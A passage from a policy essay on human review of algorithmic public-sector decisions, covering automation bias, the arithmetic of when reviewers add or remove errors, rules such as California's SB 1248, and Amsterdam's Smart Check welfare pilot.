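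The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be more careful in a survey than with a backlog of real files.

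Selective adherence could make human review unfair even where review reduces the total number of errors. If Jonas checked carefully when the software cut the hours of someone who reminded him of his mother, but approved cuts for immigrants without much thought, most of the remaining mistakes would affect immigrants.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare service. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how staff there responded when the county's risk tool showed them erroneous scores. Green, who is otherwise sceptical, acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the errors. They could also consider the reported allegation, so they did not have to rely on the score alone.

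### People, software or both?

Whether human review improves decisions depends on what the agency would do without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

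On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better. An agency whose officials now decide without software can therefore expect it to help them. But if the software alone is more accurate than the officials, the agency should expect that giving them the final say will reduce accuracy.

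Two of the tasks illustrate the difference. The researchers who ran them used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI system for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people were stronger than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. This is a problem for laws on human review, since agencies often buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

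Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which include few of the experiments in the earlier review. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse (by 0.35) than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on far fewer results because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely in both reviews, so an agency cannot predict its own results from these averages.

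### When review reduces errors

A simple calculation shows why a competent reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose software gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns a share w of the right ones. Review removes c × e errors and adds w × (1 − e), so it reduces the total only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose the software in Maria's municipality decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. If Jonas catches 30% of the errors, he corrects 30 decisions. But if he also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, he adds 45 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 115.

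With the same values of c and w, his effect depends on how good the software is:

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 40% | 400 | 120 | 30 | 310 |

Jonas reduces errors only if the software is wrong in more than one case in seven. If the municipality improves the software but not the reviewers, the reviewers may eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

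The calculation also shows why it is a mistake to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the software. A perfect reviewer of software with a 2% error rate would agree with it 98% of the time, yet Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees too often. At a 10% error rate, Jonas overturns 75 decisions in 1,000, and most of those changes are mistakes, even though overturning so many may look like diligence.

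So far every error has counted the same, but a council might weigh them differently. Suppose all 1,000 decisions were refusals of care. Jonas would then grant care to 30 people who were entitled to it and 45 who were not. A council that thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than an unnecessary grant could reasonably want him to keep reviewing. It should think differently if he reviewed approvals, because his mistakes would then take care away from people who needed it.

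The calculation also works only if someone can tell which decisions are correct, which is much harder for Maria's care hours than for an income limit.

### Public employees and language models

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured something close to c and w. In mid-2025 they gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide their claims. A control group answered alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

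Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right on their own and 76% with chatbot suggestions that were at least 96% accurate. They would have scored about 20 points higher still if they had followed every suggestion.

For 35 questions, most of them hard, the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong chatbot suggestions. Caseworkers answered correctly 72.9% of the time after a right suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. If one treats the suggestion as a draft decision and the caseworker as its reviewer, review corrected 18.5% of wrong drafts and introduced errors into 27.1% of right ones. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 59% of the time. If it was wrong on 10% of such questions, 1,000 answers would contain about 325 errors after review, compared with 100 before.

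These figures probably understate what a reviewer could do in an office, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up and about 37% failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. But the experiment suggests why review went wrong. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions. They therefore accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones. Even on the four easiest questions, a wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct answers from 75% to about 30%.

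*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Colorado officials did more realistic work. Before deciding an unemployment claim, staff often have to send questions to the claimant or the former employer. In the trial, a language model trained on past claims drafted these questions, and eight officials edited them. The officials used the model in alternate weeks, working on claims the state had already decided. Quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the model had helped write.

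All eight officials said the tool was useful. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. Two officials did write better questionnaires with it, which closed a gap between them and their colleagues. Both said it often suggested topics they would have missed. The tool could therefore make treatment more consistent, though two people are very weak evidence.

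Working conditions may explain the trial's results more than the model does. In 56% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the questionnaires that officials wrote without AI during the trial to the ones the state had originally sent, and in 26% they preferred the originals. The officials in the trial had no backlog to clear. They may also have been more skilled than average, or more careful because they knew that someone would assess their work.

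For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in Britain who work on or with AI in public services. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it "called out something completely different". The interviewee said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not checked it.

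The story is second-hand, and nobody knows how many wrong summaries other social workers have approved. The task still suits a human reviewer, because the social worker could compare the summary with the original assessment.

### What makes a better reviewer

An agency can easily make reviewers more trusting or more suspicious of automated decisions. Suspicious reviewers catch more wrong decisions than trusting ones do, but they also overturn more correct ones. To reduce errors reliably, the agency has to help reviewers tell correct decisions from wrong ones.

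Time is the most obvious requirement. With 200 letters a day, Jonas has little more than two minutes for each, which is enough to check Maria's address but not to ring her daughter. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too heavily on software. In the extreme case, Jonas approves everything, so c and w are both zero, and the municipality pays for a review that neither adds nor removes errors.

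But extra time won't help much if he sees only the information the software has already used. He can catch more errors if he can ring Maria, visit her or read her doctor's letter. He also needs to know how the software used the information it had. If its draft shows that it deducted two hours because her daughter lives nearby, he can check where the daughter lives.

The evidence on explanations in general is mixed. In the 2024 review, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 review, AI helped people more when it came with explanations, although the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Exact quotations from the relevant rules might help reviewers more, because reviewers could verify them. Gosciak and colleagues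 are now testing this.

According to Green, training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Job experience is not enough either, since in Los Angeles it was only weakly related to caseworkers' accuracy. Reviewers need to know what kinds of mistake a particular system makes, and they can learn this only if someone tells them which of their past corrections were right. Some of the British interviewees said their councils offered no formal training in AI at all, and one said that the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

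Some experiments have improved people's judgement by asking them to make a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's answer. This reduces the software's influence on them, but it requires an official to work through every case. An agency that automated to save staff time might be willing to do this only for a sample of claims or for the most serious ones.

Reviewers also need authority they can actually use. If Jonas can approve a letter with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to change it, he will probably let doubtful letters through. Allegheny County requires both steps for some overrides. This discourages careless changes, which lowers w, but it may also discourage justified ones, which lowers c. The municipality could balance this by also making him justify a random sample of his approvals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research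 that found people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

The British interviewees described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the power or ability to act. At Maria's municipality, Jonas might be responsible for catching errors while only the supplier could change the rule that caused them. He could correct Maria's letter, but the software would repeat the mistake in the next letter.

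An agency can also make review more useful by choosing which cases to send to it. Suppose the software flags 200 of the 1,000 claims as uncertain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. If Jonas reviews only those, still catching 30% of errors and spoiling 5% of right decisions, he corrects 18 decisions and spoils seven. That leaves 89 errors, compared with 115 when he reviewed everything. He would also have five times as long for each case, which should help him catch more. The 2026 review offers some support for this approach, since people and AI did better together when they divided the work, although the division may not be the cause.

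Appeals can also select cases for human review. Someone who objects will often have a reason to think the decision is wrong, and can supply facts that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. But Green points out that a right to human intervention puts the burden of asking for it on people after a decision has harmed them.

### What a reviewer can offer besides accuracy

If Maria's municipality finds that Jonas wrongly changes as many decisions as he corrects, it might still have good reasons to keep him. He can give Maria a hearing before the municipality cuts her care, and she may value putting her case to someone who has the power to change the result. An AI agent could also record her statement and reply, but it would have nothing to lose by ignoring her.

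Jonas can also answer for the decision to a court or his manager. He doesn't have to be more accurate than the software to do this, but he must have made a real choice.

A reviewer may also notice a fault that affects many people. If Jonas sees five letters in a week that deduct hours for relatives who have moved away, he can ask the director to stop the program. Correcting those five letters would barely change c, but his warning could prevent hundreds of errors. Dutch officials gave similar warnings about childcare benefits, and Australian officials about Robodebt, but their superiors ignored them.

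The second flaw Green identifies is that governments and suppliers can take credit for human review even when the reviewer provides none of these benefits. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers receive. The service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, then responded to criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that staff had to review. An agency that does this can credit the software for good results while blaming its staff for bad ones.

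Detroit's police did something similar after arresting a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done much better, but the police leadership had chosen to give them this tool. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes their position well.

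Green's claim that reviewers create a false sense of security rests mainly on cases like these. Survey experiments partly support it: Americans rated decisions made by software as far more legitimate when a professional supervised the software, even if it made just as many errors. Green would therefore require agencies to show publicly that their form of review works before they use an algorithm.

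If a municipality keeps Jonas so that Maria can have a hearing, it has to give him enough time to hear her. If he handles 200 letters a day, he can't listen to her or explain her six hours to a court, yet the municipality can still cite his signature as evidence that a person reviewed the decision.

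## Can strict rules on human-AI collaboration defeat their own purpose?

Lawmakers who require a signature like Jonas's want to protect people like Maria. But the requirement can also take up staff time, keep old ways of working in place, or encourage an agency to hide how much its software does. The risk depends partly on the kind of rule.

California's Senate Bill 1248 contained three kinds of rule. It covered state agencies that use software to decide on benefits and professional licences, as the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026) explains. It banned agencies from refusing someone on the basis of a program's output alone unless another law allowed it. It imposed process duties, which are steps an agency must take whatever the result, such as having a person review any output that pointed towards a refusal. It also set an outcome standard,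 which specifies a result and leaves the method open. Managers had to test the outputs, or a representative sample of them, "to assure acceptable accuracy", though the bill did not define "acceptable".

The bill died in the state's appropriations process in May 2026, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Nobody can observe its effects, but other laws offer some evidence.

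### Staying outside the rules

Suppose Maria's municipality wants software to set care hours. If the software decides alone, the municipality needs a law that permits this and protects her. If Jonas, an official, glances at each letter before signing it, the municipality can claim that he made the decision and that this requirement does not apply. Maria then loses the safeguards for automated decisions without getting a proper human decision. European courts and regulators look at what a reviewer actually does, so the claim may fail. But somebody has to challenge it first, and a letter signed by an official gives Maria little reason to ask how long he spent on it.

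There is no good count of agencies that have added reviewers to avoid the rules. Better evidence of avoidance comes from laws that also cover software that only assists a person. These laws should make adding a nominal reviewer pointless, but they give organisations a reason to argue that their software provides little assistance.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and to post a notice with the job advertisement. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool, and some may not have used one. Lawyers quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* described organisations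 that considered their tool "not sufficiently determinative" to need an audit. The city did little to test such claims. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Most of those employers are private, but public agencies classify their own systems too. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report any high-risk system that assists or replaces an official's discretionary decisions. For the first inventory under the law, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported such a system. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six in use.

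The legal definition was the same both times. The department found more systems because it met with agencies and questioned them about their answers. One of the six was COMPAS, which California's prisons had used for at least a decade. Another checks unemployment claims for fraud. KPBS notes that a fraud detection system at the agency that uses it paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

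The prisons department had also told Senate analysts in 2025 that it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) records this answer and the department's own list of risk assessment tools, which included COMPAS. Nine months later, the department reported three high-risk systems.

Six other agencies reported a high-risk system and then withdrew it. This can be reasonable, since one of those systems helped the finance department analyse bills. But one of the state's screening questions was whether a system's output led to an immediate decision or was part of "a more comprehensive review process". Adding human review might therefore help an agency keep a system off the list, even though the law covers systems that only assist. The inventory does not show how much weight the state gave that answer.

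The federal government has a similar weak point. OMB, the White House budget office, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI and presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial compilation, counts 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then exempted. Many of these exemptions may be correct. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security relied heavily on them, and that one unit downgraded a system without giving a reason and erased the risk-management entries it had already filled in. An analyst told the news site that there is less documentation on a system when the department lowers its risk rating.

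### Rules that fix who does what

Suppose Maria's municipality adopted a rule in 2020 that a nurse must read every applicant's medical records and that software may only add up the hours. The rule made sense when software could not interpret a doctor's letter. An AI agent can now read 60 pages and point out that two doctors disagree about Maria's hip, which would free the nurse to visit her. Under the rule, the nurse must still spend that time reading in the office.

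The experiments on human review suggest that giving a person the final say tends to help where people are better than the software at the task, and to do harm where the software is better. A rule that requires human review can therefore become harmful if it stays in force after the software has become better than people.

Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation rather than simply removing it. Software can take over routine choices while giving officials better information for complicated ones. In the Spanish region of Valencia, for instance, a system called SALER flags possible irregularities in public contracts, and civil servants assess each alert. Goldsmith and Yang also cite research suggesting that frontline staff become less willing to carry out a policy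 when it leaves them too little discretion.

Rules can also reserve a task for software. California's prison regulations require a risk score based on facts such as age, gender and criminal record. People with the highest score, 5, cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. The prisons department cannot change a score the software produced, so anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. An appeal may correct a wrong conviction date, but it offers no way to argue that an accurate record is misleading. In Arkansas, a federal official similarly refused to let nurses' "professional discretion" replace a formula for setting care hours.

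The case against fixed divisions of labour still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A good test would compare similar agencies with and without tasks reserved for officials over several years as their software improved. Such a study might miss two advantages of reserving tasks. Officials stay in practice, which matters because an agency cannot quickly replace nurses it has let go. And if the law must be amended before software takes over a task, legislators can debate the transfer of authority. Bovens and Zouridis found that system designers had often gained such authority without much scrutiny.

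### The cost of checking every case

An agency that decides 50,000 claims a year and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one needs 12,500 hours for review. If an official spends about 1,560 hours a year on casework, the reviews take eight full-time staff. Suppose 2,500 of the claims are hard, because the records conflict or the applicant cannot explain her situation on a form. The same eight people could instead spend an extra five hours on each hard claim, enough for a home visit and several phone calls.

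Reviewing only refusals and cuts takes much less staff time. If the software proposes 10,000 of them, review takes 2,500 hours and leaves four extra hours for each hard claim. This was the main idea behind SB 1248, which let software approve applicants who met set thresholds. Melhado reports in *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails* that the bill's sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, said the county offices that decide on the state's low-income health cover would be "completely overwhelmed" without automation. But another clause required staff to verify any output that might materially affect services before relying on it. An agency's lawyers could have read this as covering approvals too, which would have brought back much of the review work.

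Even a narrow review duty can cause delays. If the agency has one reviewer for those 10,000 cases, he can check about 6,240 in a year. The other 3,760 applicants wait with neither the benefit nor a refusal they can appeal.

Review takes staff away from hard cases only if the agency would otherwise assign them to those cases. It might cut the eight posts instead. Agencies often automate to save money, and a finance ministry may prefer to cut the 12,500 spare hours rather than use them for home visits. A rule that requires human work in every case at least gives managers a reason to keep the people who do it.

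Several unions opposed SB 1248, which contained such a rule. SEIU California, which represents public employees, shared many of the sponsor's concerns about automation, including the loss of professional judgement, but objected that he had not consulted enough and that the bill could interfere with contract negotiations.

### Tools that leave no record

If the municipality bans language models, Jonas could still paste Maria's medical notes into a private account on his phone, ask for a summary and copy it into her file. An approved system could have stored the notes, his instruction and the answer, but her file now contains only the summary, under his name. If the summary leaves out her second fall, a court may never learn that software was involved, and the municipality cannot search for other files with the same error.

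In 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help write a court report. The text contained errors and understated the risk to a child. Nearly 900 employees of the worker's department, about 13%, had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. The department had not banned the tool and had given staff little specific guidance on it, so the case is better evidence that unrecorded use can become common where guidance is lacking than that bans cause it. The commissioner ordered the department to block such tools for child protection staff, which protects children's data on office computers but does not prevent staff from using the tools on private phones.

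California is offering its staff an approved alternative called Poppy, an assistant that uses commercial language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to draft documents and research policy. KPBS reports that 67 state departments contributed to the pilot and that the state planned to start launching it more widely in July 2026. Officials with a convenient approved tool have less reason to use a private account, but how much difference this makes is unknown. Poppy does not appear in the state's inventory of high-risk systems. Its omission is understandable if staff use it to draft emails, but less so if a caseworker uses it to summarise the evidence for a decision.

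### When procedure weakens the agency

These drawbacks might be acceptable if more procedure reliably made government more legitimate. Nicholas Bagley (2019) doubts that it does. *The Procedure Fetish* is about the legal steps an American agency must complete before it can act, such as studies, public consultations and court review.

Bagley argues that people's belief in an agency's legitimacy depends largely on whether it seems capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair. Procedures can help, for instance by making officials consider something they would have ignored, but they also take up staff and time. If an agency has more duties than it can perform, it slows down or skips steps, and its critics cite the delay or the breach as proof that government is incompetent. He thinks the American freedom of information law has this effect, because agencies cannot meet its demands and every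 late reply makes their failure visible.

His longest example is a rule defining which wetlands federal law protects. Two agencies reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and answered more than a million comments. Many of the comments asked for a fixed distance from protected waters instead of a vague standard, and the agencies agreed. Several states then sued, complaining that the draft had not prepared them for this change, although many of them had asked for it. By 2019, after a series of conflicting court orders, the new rule applied in roughly half the states and older rules applied in the rest.

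Bagley also points out that some powerful institutions are popular despite having few such constraints. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without public consultation, and 63% of Americans viewed it favourably in 2018. He admits that popularity is only loosely related to legitimacy. American police forces are a weaker example. They operate under few administrative procedures, and 57% of the public expressed strong confidence in them, but he notes that their legitimacy is in doubt in minority communities, whose members often have the most experience of what the police do.

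Bagley is more sceptical of procedure when an agency deals with companies than with individuals. He accepts that formal procedure may increase legitimacy when someone's personal rights are at stake. His argument is therefore a weak objection to giving Maria a hearing, but a stronger one to making her municipality complete the same long assessment for a program that transcribes meetings as for one that sets care hours. No agency has yet clearly lost public support because AI rules slowed it down, so the argument is a warning about what could happen.

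### What strict rules protect

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes nearly the opposite view. He treats reasons, participation and review as first-order requirements for AI in government, alongside accuracy and efficiency. His central claim, which concerns perceived legitimacy, is that people judge power by its results but also ask who made the rules, why, and how to challenge a decision. He predicts that without good answers to these questions, even a system that works well can provoke resistance and then a regulatory backlash.

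Something like this happened to the Dutch SyRI fraud search and Britain's exam algorithm. Abiri relies heavily on the example of social media, where public distrust has grown along with calls for regulation. But the platforms continued to spread, which suggests that an unpopular system can survive for a long time.

The best evidence for strict rules is that they can help expose errors. In Arkansas, duties to explain cuts and consult on new rules gave disabled people grounds to sue, and their lawsuits uncovered coding mistakes. California's inventory is a more modest success. The reporting duty behind it produced nothing useful in its first year, but it gave the technology department a reason to ask again, and the legislature now knows about six systems.

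Rules requiring human review can also restrain cost-cutting, but only if the review is thorough enough to add substantial cost. Australia's government forecast about 783,000 Robodebt cases for 2016–17. A compulsory 15-minute check of each would have taken about 125 full-time staff, a small expense compared with the savings the government hoped for. A two-hour check, including a call to the employer, would have taken about 1,000. At that cost, the government might have pursued far fewer people, and staff would have had a chance to notice that many of them owed nothing.

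Rules may also speed up adoption by creating trust, but this is less certain. The idea is plausible because a cautious manager may refuse to buy software until someone has defined who is responsible for its mistakes. In survey experiments, supervision made software seem more legitimate even when it did not reduce errors, but approval in a survey does not show that offices would adopt the software faster.

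Abiri acknowledges that procedure can win acceptance it doesn't deserve. He cites research in China in which the mere form of legality made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Being heard and treated with respect had a larger effect. He warns that organisations can gain trust by displaying policies, training courses and review boards that change little. He thinks a meaningful review of a decision requires an impartial reviewer who has access to the relevant information, works to a published deadline, and can correct both the decision and the rule that caused it. Bagley would probably object less to a few duties of this kind than to a long list of forms.

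### Forecasts, complaints and measured costs

Much of the evidence that AI rules are expensive consists of forecasts by the organisations that would have to follow them. In 2025 California considered AB 1018, which would have required impact assessments, notices, appeals and outside audits for automated systems in the public and private sectors. The Senate's analysis suggested the bill might cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

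Individual forecasts varied widely. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million initially and $24 million a year after that. The State Controller's Office estimated $1.4 million for the first year and $761,000 a year in the long run, if it used any covered systems. The state's water regulator said the definition was so vague that it might include Excel workbooks. The regulator would then have to assess each workbook or find a way to work without it, so an overly broad definition could make an agency give up tools that nobody had meant to restrict.

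California's court administrators feared losing the risk scores that judges use before trial. Universities, non-profit organisations and the state of Virginia had developed these tools and had little financial reason to carry out new assessments for California. If they refused, the requirement to assess the tools would have effectively banned their use there.

These concerns are specific and sometimes plausible, but the costs were still estimates, which appear to predate amendments that excluded generative AI and reduced some of the duties. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* says that software trade groups and the state's Chamber of Commerce complained more vaguely that the bill would overwhelm organisations and stifle innovation. Members of these groups sell or use the products the bill would have regulated.

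Rules do not seem to have stopped American agencies from using AI. Among the 29 federal agencies that had published data by early February 2026, the number of active uses rose 77% in a year, from 1,684 to 2,987, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Agencies had to disclose these uses throughout that period, and hundreds of the uses counted as high-impact. But the White House was also telling departments to remove red tape, and better reporting may explain some of the rise. Adoption might also have been faster with fewer rules.

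Agencies may also not have borne the full burden of the safeguards, because they had until April 2026 to put them in place and could keep using their systems in the meantime. In February Biometric Update reported that the FBI's use of high-impact AI appeared to be outpacing its documented precautions. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reports that agencies' compliance plans differed widely in how they handled such systems, which suggests that the same rules can impose very different burdens.

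Officials describe several obstacles besides regulation. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023, about 70% called a lack of skills a barrier to using AI. In a 2025 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, officials at most of the 12 agencies studied said that existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, could hinder their use of generative AI. They also cited technical resources and budgets as obstacles. These answers are more informative than a minister's speech about excessive regulation, but they are still opinions, and an official may find it easier to blame a privacy rule than to admit that a project was badly planned.

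### Which rules carry which risks

The ratings below are judgements based on this uneven evidence.

| Risk | Bans and reserved tasks | Process duties | Outcome standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies avoid the rule | High if it applies only when software decides alone | High if agencies classify their own systems | Lower if the standard covers every decision, whoever makes it |
| The division of labour becomes outdated | High | Moderate, and higher if the rule says who must perform each step | Low |
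| Staff have less time for hard cases | High if a person must decide every case | Depends on how many cases need the step and how long it takes | Usually low, because a sample can be enough |
| Staff use unapproved tools | High if the banned tool is useful | Moderate, and higher if approval is slow | Low, but tests miss tools that staff hide |

Outcome standards look best in most rows, but they can miss errors concentrated in one group. Suppose an agency meets a target of deciding 98% of its 50,000 claims correctly. The 1,000 errors could still include 600 of the 1,500 claims from people whose relatives live between 10 and 15 kilometres away, an error rate of 40% for that group. A random sample of 500 claims would contain only about 15 from this group, and the auditors might not think to check where claimants' relatives live.

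The standard also requires a correct answer to measure against, and there is none for how many care hours Maria should get. Even if there were, meeting the target would not give her a hearing or tell her why she got six hours. If she is among the 2%, she needs a process duty that lets her prove it.

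## Which arrangements protect accountability and still allow experiment?

An audit can show a municipality how often its software is wrong, and a hearing can show whether it was wrong about Maria, but neither replaces the other. In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) identify six threats to the input, throughput and output legitimacy of government algorithms, and similarly argue that there is "no silver bullet" against them. An earlier overview, *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* (Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens, 2021), covered concerns as different as discrimination and damage to the separation of powers. Removing nationality from a model, for example, may reduce discrimination, but it won't give parliament more control over the agency.

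Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer want a "calibrated" response that combines several mechanisms, including legal structures, citizen participation and closer monitoring. Many of these mechanisms do not require an official to check every case, which leaves an agency some time and money to try new tools.

### Approval before use

Green would make agencies clear two hurdles before they use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

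One arrangement would first require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests. A reliable algorithm could set a fixed fine largely by itself, but an unreliable one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. An agency that planned to rely on human reviewers would have to show by experiment that they could review the algorithm effectively. It would test laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, and then its own staff.

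The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on how it will use the technology and what effects it expects. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies could use notice and comment, which Colorado skipped when it coded its benefit rules.

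None of the existing policies Green reviewed in 2022 required agencies to test, before launch, how people and an algorithm worked together, so his full proposal is largely untried. His assumption that algorithms are unsuited to discretion because they follow predetermined rules is also dated, since AI agents need not follow such rules. The better reason for caution today is that discretion involves choices, such as how much risk to accept, that someone with authority needs to make.

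### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam followed much of this advice when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the project from 2019. City investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit applicants unannounced, but they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. Officials wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who choose which applications to investigate. They hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

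The city chose a type of model that experts can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

Criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

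In a test on recent applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

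| | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the second measure and to Dutch people by the third. An imperfect model generally can't satisfy every such measure at once when two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

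The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The reweighting almost closed the gap between the two groups, but it widened another gap, between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not set out to correct.

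In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also reversed, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

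Compared with Robodebt, this was a success for accountability. The city measured the harm itself, and a politician who answered to the council ended the project within months. But the council had played little part until then. Its members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

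The model probably flagged too many people because its training data made its risk estimates far too high. More than half the cases in that data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have helped. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men. The number for women is about 22% higher, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many of each, the same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

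Amsterdam has not yet held its staff to the standard it applied to its software. After the pilot, the city went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

### A trial that can answer the question

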